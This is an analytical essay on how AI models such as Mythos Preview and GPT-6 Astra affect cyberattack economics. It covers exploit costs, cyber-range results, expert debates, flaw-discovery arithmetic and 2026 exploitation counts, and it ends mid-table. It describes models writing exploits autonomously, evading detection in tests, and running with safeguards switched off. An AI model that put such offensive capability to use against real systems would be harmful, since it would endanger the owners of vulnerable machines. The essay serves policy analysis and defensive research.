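Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets a stranger crash a machine over the network, and the run that found it cost less than $50. But Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, for a total of just under $20,000, and, as Carlini and colleagues point out, could not know in advance which of them would succeed.

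Suppose that one run in a thousand finds this flaw. The chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^n

The chance of finding the flaw is about 63% with 1,000 runs and 95% with 3,000. At $20 a run, a 95% chance requires a budget of about $60,000.

The cost per flaw is lower if the buyer will take any flaw, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost about $500 to find, but somebody also has to check them. RAND's study of exploit writers assumed that an expert costs $210,000 a year, or $840 per working day. If each finding takes a day to check and report, checking all 40 costs $33,600, compared with about $20,000 for the search. An attacker could save money by checking only the most promising findings, but a defender who ignores the rest may leave a serious flaw in place.

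The second well-known figure is for an n-day exploit. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In RAND's records, experts needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit, or about $12,700 at the same salary. The model's exploit took less than a twentieth of that time and cost about a sixth as much.

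This comparison somewhat favors the model. If half of its attempts fail and each failure costs as much as a success, each working exploit costs $4,000. The RAND experts were mostly exploiting unpublished flaws in many kinds of software, while the model started from a published fix. The Linux exploit also worked only for someone who already had an account, on a machine with a setting enabled that most well-protected systems turn off.

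The June study gives better figures because it covers a fixed set of flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 Windows flaws within six hours for about $2,200, and wrote eight full exploits for $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. Adding the cost of triggering the flaws raises that to at most $2,240 each. On Firefox, its first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, so matching them would require running all the attempts at once and paying for the slower ones too.

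Xiao and colleagues compare these hours with earlier attacks, such as WannaCry, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. That gap shows how long attackers waited, not how long they worked on the exploit. In 2003, Robert Graham's colleague had a rough exploit for the Blaster flaw about three hours after the patch. Such speed is therefore not new, but only a few specialists could work that fast then. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

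In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws and 8 of 18 Firefox flaws, and the Firefox exploits took 12 hours. Their claim that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in a single afternoon therefore goes too far. Their doubts about Microsoft's predictions, which many administrators use to decide what to patch first, are better supported. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of them. A crash does not prove such a rating wrong, but the model also wrote a full exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

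These prices are part of F, the fixed cost in the condition for a profitable attack. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the prices exclude the cost of finding vulnerable machines, getting the exploit to them and avoiding detection. All the Windows exploits also require the attacker to be able to run programs on the machine already, so the attacker would first need a stolen password, a deceived employee or a remote exploit.

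Another Anthropic test, SCONE-bench, measures how much money models can steal in a simulation from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Even logic bugs are easy to grade this way, because the money has either moved or not. The version that Cheng and colleagues used in May contained 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. Most of the difference came from a few valuable contracts, so the total depends more on which contracts a model can exploit than on how often it succeeds.

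### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own products, and it had an interest in impressive results. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview separately. The institute used short exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and longer ones called cyber ranges, which imitate a company's network. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

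The ranges come closer to measuring c, the work an attacker must do for each target. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from the first look around a network to full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, but failed a second range based on industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to the institute's announcement, as quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

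Nobody was defending these networks, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and they started inside the network. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. Many companies fit that description, including some of the small firms without maintenance staff that ransomware gangs already attack.

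The AI Security Institute also tracks progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the faster trend. The estimate changed too much in a few months to be a good basis for forecasting, but progress is very rapid by either version.

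In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an early internal version of Mythos Preview, or at tests too easy to show a difference.

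Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. After Anthropic gave the model to selected companies and open-source projects under Project Glasswing, the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them.

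The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and made four false reports. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and it has been checked far more than most software, but this result suggests that models could already find most vulnerabilities before they could exploit them.

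Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws was making fewer false reports and better judging which flaws were serious. Part of this advantage comes from its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This would lower costs by reducing human checking, which can cost more than the search itself.

### Results from the second half of 2026

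Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and it was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of long attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, had completed none.

The next large improvement came with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it completed 59% of attempts on CyScenarioBench, against 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also set both models 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a browser's JavaScript engine, though Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox.

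Irregular, which did this work with OpenAI, had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the predictions were evidently poor. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

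GPT-6 Astra was about as good at avoiding detection as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding in 52% of Irregular's evasion exercises compared with 51%. An attacker who can write exploits cheaply but gets caught about half the time still has a serious problem, because each detection may reveal the exploit.

OpenAI's own tests gave a more worrying result. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model found several previously unknown flaws in operating systems and, within 12 hours, wrote an exploit that let an ordinary user take full control of a system with a hardened kernel. OpenAI calls a model's cyber abilities "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected important systems without human help. Before the release, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached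 this level. Irregular's results do not settle whether it had, because a model can fail against every fully hardened target in one test and still write a working exploit in another.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

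The fastest of the 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Like the OpenBSD figure, this price was known only afterwards, but it is less misleading because no completed run failed. But a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop ordinary customers from using the model for attacks.

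Such safeguards offer less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Open models are also cheaper. One long attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to the institute's figures in The Decoder. Twenty hours of a human expert's time would cost about $2,100 at RAND's salary figure. But the model prices are per attempt, and a cheap model can't replace the expert if it never reaches the end of the range. The institute warned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in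 the spring.

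## The arguments over whether cheap exploits will upset the balance

An exploit does no harm until somebody uses it against a machine that still has the flaw. People who expect AI to upset the balance must therefore show more than that models can write exploits. They argue that most software was safe because few experts had time to attack it, that AI ends this shortage, that patches will not reach machines in time, and that attackers will use the exploits that become easy to write. Specialists dispute all four claims, though some sceptics accept that the models are as capable as the tests suggest.

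### Whether a shortage of experts protected most software

Ptacek argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that both well-built defences and a shortage of expert attention protected people. He recalls that about ten years after the first memory-corruption exploits, the best exploit writers were studying how font libraries arrange their data in memory. Font code handles data from untrusted sources, and it helped them break into browsers. They put up with the tedious work because a browser exploit brought money and status.

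Hardly anyone did the same for routers, printers or the databases of regional banks. A criminal who broke into one of these might collect a ransom, but a reliable Chrome exploit was worth more, so the most skilled people worked on Chrome. Ptacek says that every IT department in North America came to rely on this calculation, and that it no longer holds.

David Adrian, who has worked on Chrome's security, disagrees. In June 2026, on Security Cryptography Whatever, a podcast he hosts with Ptacek, he said that a lack of demand, not supply, had limited zero-day attacks before AI. Breaking into computers was a bad career choice for anyone with the skills, he argued, and those who chose it anyway could usually attack unpatched machines instead. Ptacek agreed with him about the most valuable targets, because the governments that wanted a way into Chrome already had one and worried more about the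 cost of keeping it working than about having spares.

Adrian's account fits browsers and phones, where a few rich buyers had the exploits they needed. It fits obscure products less well, because high prices were part of the reason for the low demand for those exploits. Chauvin goes further, arguing that many neglected targets were already worth attacking and that criminals lacked the time to attack them. If so, cheaper labour would lead to more attacks even if nobody's motives changed.

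### Whether AI ends the shortage

In October 2025, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI would not have to be better than the best experts to turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities". Excelling at speed or scale alone could be enough.

In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), recorded that March, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said he thought he would still beat the model at finding vulnerabilities if both had 300 lines of code and equal time. But he could not read every file in the Linux kernel, so he had to rely on his sense of where to look. The model could search every file, and it did not matter if half of its work was wasted.

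Ptacek adds that language models are unusually well suited to writing exploits, because they have been trained on the published literature on each class of flaw and can test whether an exploit works. He spent a week discussing his forecast with experienced researchers. None disagreed about the direction of the change, but some doubted that it would go as far as he expected. One, at a large software company, thought layered defences would keep exploits hard to write even after flaws became easy to find. Another pointed out that many techniques have never been published, so models may not be able to learn them.

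Zalewski was similarly cautious on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. In the results he had seen, models were applying known methods on a larger scale and finding familiar kinds of flaws. They had not uncovered an endless supply of zero-days in OpenSSH, a carefully written program for logging in to remote machines. Another speaker said that AI tools had found no severe memory flaws in BoringSSL, Google's encryption library, though they had found many in similar libraries.

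Ptacek responds to the point about layers by arguing that, for an AI agent, four defences are the same kind of problem repeated four times. Soon after he wrote this, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Layers evidently do not always stop such models, but they still help. When Irregular tested the stronger GPT-6 Astra, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

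The doubt about unpublished techniques is harder to test. Mythos Preview wrote one Chrome exploit using an approach that two experts had dismissed as too complex, which suggests that it can do more than follow published instructions. Ptacek's forecast is best supported for software that never had layered defences, the same software he says experts neglected.

### Whether patches can arrive in time

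Ptacek is less worried about phones and browsers, because they update themselves and have well-funded security teams. To update many devices in banks and hospitals, he writes, someone has to drive to the site and push a physical button.

Schneier and Barath Raghavan make a similar distinction in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), but also consider how easily a suspected flaw can be confirmed. Makers of phones, browsers and major Internet services can both confirm flaws and patch them. Flaws in a fridge or an industrial controller are fairly easy to confirm but may be impossible to patch. In a cloud system with thousands of interacting services, a flaw may be easy to see in the code but hard to reproduce. For systems where flaws are hard to confirm or patch, they recommend the old remedies of putting the system behind a strict firewall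 and giving each part only the access it needs.

Zalewski replied to such worries that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. If AI makes Chrome flaws easier to find, Google can also search for them and restore the earlier balance, or even improve on it. This answer is good for finding flaws but weaker for fixing them. Zalewski himself said that someone looking for flaws is happy if half the results are right, but nobody would install patches that are right only 90% of the time.

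Carlini agreed that fixing was the harder job. A host of the podcast he appeared on guessed that each Firefox bug took an engineer a day to fix. By that guess, Mozilla spent about twice as long fixing some thirty bugs as Anthropic had spent preparing the search that found them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of the delay came from Anthropic having people check reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming the maintainers.

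Attackers also have an easier schedule. Adrian suggested that a firm selling exploits could search for a few months, live off the sales and then search again. A software maker has to check every change, fix what it finds and keep the same mistakes from returning.

After that, owners still have to install the patches, and Healey cites an average of 243 days for organisations to do so. He expects AI-driven defence to benefit mainly the "security one percent", who have the money and staff to use it, and the customers of large platforms that run it for them. He doubts it will cover factories, satellites, weapons or home routers. Those who rely on it could also lose it for political reasons, as happened when the US government briefly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

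### Whether attackers will use what becomes cheap

Carlini compared the situation to the years from 2002 to 2004. People had written software with little thought for security, and then knowledge of how to exploit it spread widely. He feared a return to those years, with a new worm taking down half the Internet every few days.

But he was not sure that new zero-days were the greater danger. He said most break-ins happen because someone forgot to patch a service or misconfigured it, and that a model could find and exploit such mistakes for people who know nothing about memory corruption. He had no way to measure this danger because he could not probe strangers' machines.

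The end of the worm era is evidence against his fear. By 2006, exploits for new Windows flaws were usually available within a day or two, yet large worms became rare, with exceptions such as Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017. Easy access to exploits was not enough to bring back steady worm outbreaks, at least while many machines were hidden and attackers had better ways to make money.

Zalewski thinks the security industry has long exaggerated the importance of zero-days. Attackers mostly get into companies through more basic problems, so he does not expect five times as many zero-days to change much. He worries more that AI will help attackers write convincing messages to a company's executives and try every possible way into its network. Attackers also have little reason to be careful, since an agent that deletes a database by mistake deletes the victim's data, not theirs. *Cybersecurity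 after Mythos*, from the interview programme MTS, gives the example of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that used stolen login details to spread through public software packages in spring 2026, while everyone was discussing Mythos Preview.

Ptacek answered Zalewski with the history of SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor to a website slip commands to its database. Once researchers understood it, he recalled, many systems that had been hard to break into became trivial to break into within a couple of months. On his first paid security test, he got in at the first attempt. Zalewski replied that defenders had since eliminated whole classes of flaws, at least at companies like Google. Both accounts can be right, since zero-days may matter little in ordinary years but a great deal during the months or years when a new kind of attack is spreading faster than the defences against it.

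Healey expects such a period now. He thinks software vulnerabilities will again matter more than deception, as they did in the days of the worms. But five of the ten outbreaks he lists from those days, including Melissa and ILOVEYOU, spread mainly by tricking people, and those five seem to have caused more than half of the losses he cites.

Healey mostly uses "deception" to mean hiding inside a network for months. In that sense, the list supports him, and a return to the early 2000s would mean fast, noisy attacks in place of patient ones. Software flaws would not necessarily be the main way in, however. Healey cites a claim that AI-written phishing messages have begun to outperform those written by human testers, and patching does not protect against phishing.

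Chauvin also expects the longest-lasting harm to come from AI doing the work that follows a break-in, rather than from new exploits. Once inside a network, an intruder has to explore it and decide what is worth stealing, and AI can increasingly do both. He thinks this could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, and that it may remain a problem long after flaws have become rare. In the condition for a profitable attack, this use of AI lowers c, the cost per target, and better software would do little to reverse that.

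### What happens when both sides search

Many of the people who fear the next few years expect defenders to gain in the end. Carlini and colleagues think defenders will eventually use models to fix flaws before new code ships, but warn that "the transitional period may be tumultuous". Schneier and Raghavan answered "The defense eventually, probably" when asked whether AI would favour offence or defence, but said a few years of constant hacks could come first. The main reason for this optimism, which Schneier gives in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, also April 2026), is that no attacker can use a flaw again once defenders have patched it.

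Chauvin traces both the fear and the hope to how much of the world's software each side can search for flaws. While searching took a lot of work, attackers and defenders each covered a small part of it and rarely found the same flaws, which he calls sparse sampling. Even if defenders fixed every flaw they found, attackers could still use nearly all of the ones they had found themselves. With dense sampling, which AI may make possible, both sides search almost everything, so defenders find most of the flaws that attackers find.

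Suppose there are 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share x of them. The attacker finds 100x, and the defender has missed a fraction 1 − x of those. The attacker therefore keeps

100 × x × (1 − x)

If a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds 5% of them, and the defender fixes the ones it finds, the attacker is left with an average of 4.75 usable flaws. That number rises to a maximum of 25 when each side finds half the flaws. It falls to 9 when each finds 90%, and returns to 4.75 only when each finds 95%. Giving both sides the same better tools can therefore make defenders worse off for quite a long time before it helps them.

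Even nine flaws may be too many to leave to the attacker. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* summarises Ross Anderson's argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, who needs only one, while the defender has to find them all. Both sides would have to find about 99% of the flaws to leave the attacker with fewer than one on average.

The defender does better by starting first. If there are 100 flaws, a defender who has found 75% of them leaves an attacker who has found 25% with only about six. Project Glasswing gave defenders early access for this reason. But if the attacker gets the same tools and the defender finds nothing more, the attacker has almost 19.

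The defender's position also improves if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Chauvin thinks they probably will if they run the same model on the same code. If a fraction r of the attacker's finds duplicate the defender's and the rest are independent, the attacker is left with 1 − r times as many flaws as if all the finds were independent. With r at 80%, that means about four flaws instead of 19. Attackers can reduce the overlap by searching where defenders have not. They already do this with fuzzing, using the reports OSS-Fuzz publishes on which code its fuzzers reach.

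Chance also reduces the overlap. Carlini said that at some starting points in a program, the model found a bug in only 2 of 20 runs. At that rate, a defender who searches once has a 10% chance of finding the bug, and one who searches twenty times has an 88% chance. Two people who each search once with the same model will often find different bugs, so defenders can count on the overlap only if they search many times.

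The calculation also assumes that every owner installs every patch immediately. In practice, attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was and exploit it on any machine that lacks the patch, even if they would never have found the flaw themselves. If a machine lacks a share u of the patches, attackers have another 100 × x × u flaws to use against it.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable if all patches are installed | Usable if 30% of patches are missing | Usable if the device is never patched |
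|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 6.25 | 9.75 |
| 25% | 18.75 | 26.25 | 43.75 |
| 50% | 25 | 40 | 75 |
| 75% | 18.75 | 41.25 | 93.75 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 99 |

A machine missing 30% of its patches is still worse off at 90% than at 25%. On a device that never gets patches, every flaw that defenders find and publish can only add to what attackers know. The share of missing patches should shrink once defenders have found most of the old flaws, because patches will come less often and owners can catch up. Chauvin therefore expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough but later years to be better.

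### Whether flaws run out

The number of flaws is not fixed at 100, because programmers add new ones and better models can find ones that earlier models missed. Suppose each side has found 90 of the 100 flaws that current models can find, and a new model can find another 100. When each side has found half of the new ones, the attacker has 9 + 25, or 34, that the defender has not found. Each large improvement in the models could start the cycle again.

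Carlini said in March that he did not know whether the flaws would run out, and that stronger models might keep widening the range of flaws they could find. Chauvin is more optimistic. His best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and fuzzers, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs it examined. He thinks most severe flaws are easy to spot once somebody reads the right piece of code, except for some kinds, such as those that appear only when two events happen in a particular order, and that nobody had read much of this code looking for flaws. If he is right, no later model can find as many old flaws in those programs as Mythos Preview did. His estimate covers only programs that someone has searched.

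New code could be safer if a model checks every change before release. Carlini would not be surprised if such checks caught half of the flaws that programmers add by accident. But Schneier wrote in April that programs written by AI were generally full of vulnerabilities, and that one of the main unknowns was how much they would improve. If programmers produced three times as much code with as many flaws per line, and checks caught half of them, users would receive 50% more flaws than before.

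Researchers were already arguing about this in 2004. Rescorla looked at individual releases of software, which contain a fixed number of flaws on the day they ship. If the flaws are running out, people should find them at a falling rate:

rate = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the number of flaws at the start, t is the time since release, and b measures how quickly people find the flaws. With 100 flaws and a b of 0.35 per year, people find them at a rate of 35 a year at first and about half that after two years. Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate from his data. If the rate is constant, the supply of flaws is unlimited for practical purposes.

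On Bugtraq, Daniel Whelan compared fixing flaws to bailing out a leaking ship, which can be useful even if the water level stays the same. The analogy fits software that is still growing, because new flaws keep coming in. It fits Rescorla's data less well, because he assumed that a release gained no new flaws after it shipped.

Rescorla also worked out when publishing a flaw and its patch does more good than keeping quiet. The condition is

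p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. Private harm is what attackers do before anyone publishes it, and public harm is what they do afterwards to machines without the patch. If the two harms are equal, p has to be above 50%. AI raises p, because attackers may be running the same model. It also raises public harm by making it faster to turn patches into exploits. If public harm doubles, p has to be above 67%. Finding flaws therefore becomes more worthwhile with AI only if owners install patches quickly enough to limit the damage.

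Rescorla assumed that different people mostly find different flaws. In a June 2004 e-mail exchange, also titled *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that his experience had been the opposite. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. RAND later found that outsiders rediscovered few of the flaws in one secret stockpile each year. This supports Rescorla's assumption for human searchers, but it is little evidence about people who use the same AI model.

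Ozment and Schechter tested the idea in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them. The first version studied already contained 87 of them. Developers fixed 55 of these old flaws during the first seven of the fifteen versions and 29 during the last seven. The decline was statistically significant but slow, and half of the old flaws lasted at least 2.6 years.

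Ozment and Schechter dated each flaw from the source code, so their evidence that flaws run out is stronger than Rescorla's evidence that they do not. But they could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could have come from fewer people searching. Serious flaws can also remain when the rate of reports falls, as the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD in 2026 shows.

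MTS takes that discovery as a sign that flaws are finite, since otherwise the model would have found a thousand such bugs in OpenBSD. The argument is reasonable, but MTS counts only one old bug, while Anthropic's thousand runs produced several dozen other findings. MTS also suggests a better test, which is to count the flaws that the next generation of models finds in programs Mythos Preview has already searched.

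Estimates of how many flaws remain vary enormously. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the speakers imagined one serious bug for every thousand lines of Chrome's code. In 20 million lines, that would be 20,000 bugs, and an AI that found ten a day would need five and a half years to find them all. Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code added or changed in any version of OpenBSD. At that density, Chrome would have 660, and the same AI would find them all in just over two months. Chrome could easily have more, since the OpenBSD figure leaves out flaws that nobody had reported.

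Schneier expects the number of published flaws to rise as AI models improve, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find. He made this prediction in a September 2026 post (Schneier on Security, *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*), just before Microsoft released a record number of patches. He did not say how high the number would go or when it would start to fall.

### How far the comparison with 2001 goes

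Many of Code Red's victims did not know they had a web server, so they never thought of patching it. The owners of cameras, thermostats and home routers are in much the same position today. Some of these devices cannot be patched. A worm that exploited one widely used model would also find many identical targets, as Code Red did.

Shared code makes the resemblance stronger, because many products that look different contain the same free components, as owners discovered when they had to search their systems for Log4j. Schneier notes in Schneier on Security that attackers can spread the effort of finding one flaw over many targets, while fixing it may require many companies to cooperate. He thinks this could change if people start using programs that AI writes just for them, because attackers would rarely have a copy to study. That would bring back some of the variety that limited exploits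 in the 1990s.

The comparison is much weaker for ordinary computers and phones. In 2001 most owners had to install patches themselves, and millions of Windows machines accepted connections from anyone on the Internet. Today the most widely used systems install updates automatically, and most home computers sit behind a router that hides them from a worm like Code Red. Such a worm would spread much more slowly, and current mitigations would make many of its attempts on the remaining machines fail. The makers of major software could also use Mythos Preview months before most attackers could get anything similar, whereas defenders had no early access to the worm writers' tools.

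These protections have gaps. Automatic updates do not help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and mitigations against memory corruption do not stop attacks that exploit logic bugs. Chauvin expects attackers to put AI agents inside malicious programs to help them cope with differently configured machines, so differences between machines may offer less protection than they used to. Home routers hide a family's computers from the Internet but are exposed to it themselves, and they often run software that nobody has updated since the router was installed.

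## What has happened to attacks and defences in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that models with such skills could make cyberattacks of all kinds much more frequent and destructive. It therefore gave the model first to people who defend important software, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. Over the following months, attackers exploited more serious flaws than in 2025, and some used AI to do it. But they still did not exploit most published flaws, and nothing like the Code Red worm appeared.

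The two main counts of these attacks led to different conclusions about AI's effect. VulnCheck, a company that keeps a catalogue of flaws used in real attacks, covered January to June, and its researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that the impact of AI had been "real but modest" and that the evidence did not support the hype. Google's threat intelligence group, which investigates break-ins and tracks the people behind them, covered January 2025 to August 2026 and concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws.

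### Two counts of exploited flaws

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the same period. For every 100 newly published flaws, VulnCheck listed 1.4 as newly exploited, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023.

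Google found a much larger increase. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, reports 141 exploited flaws in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives monthly averages of 10.5 in 2025 and 18 in 2026, a rise of about 70%. The subtitle of Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the rise at "almost 100%", but the article itself gives the same averages as Mascellino, so 70% is the better figure.

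One reason for the difference is that VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its catalogue in 2025, seven times as many as Google counted. A third of the flaws it added in early 2026 were in content management systems, which people use to run websites, and most of these were in WordPress add-ons. VulnCheck relies on other organisations to report attacks. Seventy-nine organisations were the first to report an attack on at least one flaw, and one of them, Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress security, was first for 70 flaws. A large rise in attacks on important business software could therefore make little difference to VulnCheck's total.

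VulnCheck also counts old flaws that attackers have only now started to use, or have only now been caught using, while Google counts almost entirely new ones. Google found that attackers had exploited one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such statistics, lists 57,883 flaws published in the first eight months. At that rate, about 134 of them would have been exploited, which is close to Google's total of 141.

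But VulnCheck saw little growth among new flaws either. Attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in comparable half-years of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The remaining difference from Google's figures probably comes from severity and timing. Google rated 28 of the flaws exploited in 2025 as high-risk, compared with 75 in the first eight months of 2026, or four times as many per month. Its figures also cover July and August, which VulnCheck's do not, and in August it counted 22 zero-days, twice the monthly average for the year.

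Google thinks most of the growth came from n-days. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, while n-days, the remainder, rose from about 2.5 to seven. The researchers suggested, only as a possibility, that attackers were using AI to study patches and published exploit code (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The rise also began before Mythos Preview existed. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly published and exploited flaws of high severity in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

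### Whether attackers prefer the flaws that AI finds

Garrity found no sign that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws found by AI. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with one from researchers at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the two lists, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of flaws in general.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that are years old, while AI-found flaws are mostly recent. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 35,000 flaws were published in the half-year, so the 200 that attackers exploited within a month are 0.6% of them. Attackers used AI-found flaws at about twice that rate. However, some of the AI-found flaws had been public for more than a month. With only 14 cases, and allowing for chance alone, the true rate for AI-found flaws could be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

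Google assessed what an attacker could do with each flaw, not whether anyone had used it. Half of the flaws that it thought AI had probably found allowed remote code execution (running programs on the machine from elsewhere), compared with 26% of other flaws. Google also rated 58% of these flaws as medium-risk, compared with 28% of the rest.

Google attributed the difference largely to where researchers point their AI agents, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). If half of all flaws in exposed network services allow a remote takeover, then half the flaws found by a tool that searches only those services will allow one, however the tool works. The difference therefore does not show that AI is better than people at spotting dangerous mistakes.

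Both sets of figures also omit many flaws found by AI. The public register of flaws has no standard way to record that AI found one, and companies that run software on their own servers often fix a flaw without registering it. Customers of those companies benefit most from the unrecorded finds, because attackers never get a patch to study.

The flaw that worries Google most was in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found it, and the flaw became public in February. Within four days one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. They stole data and installed other malicious programs. Defenders want agents to find such flaws, but once this one was public, attackers broke into some systems before their owners had fixed them. Google described such cases as an early indicator, not an established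 trend.

### Why time to exploit runs from minus seven days to 80

Garrity reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Taken alone, this suggests that attackers became a third faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of the same study, has a chart with more detail. One set of figures in the chart is unlabelled, but adds up to VulnCheck's total for 2025.

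| From publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
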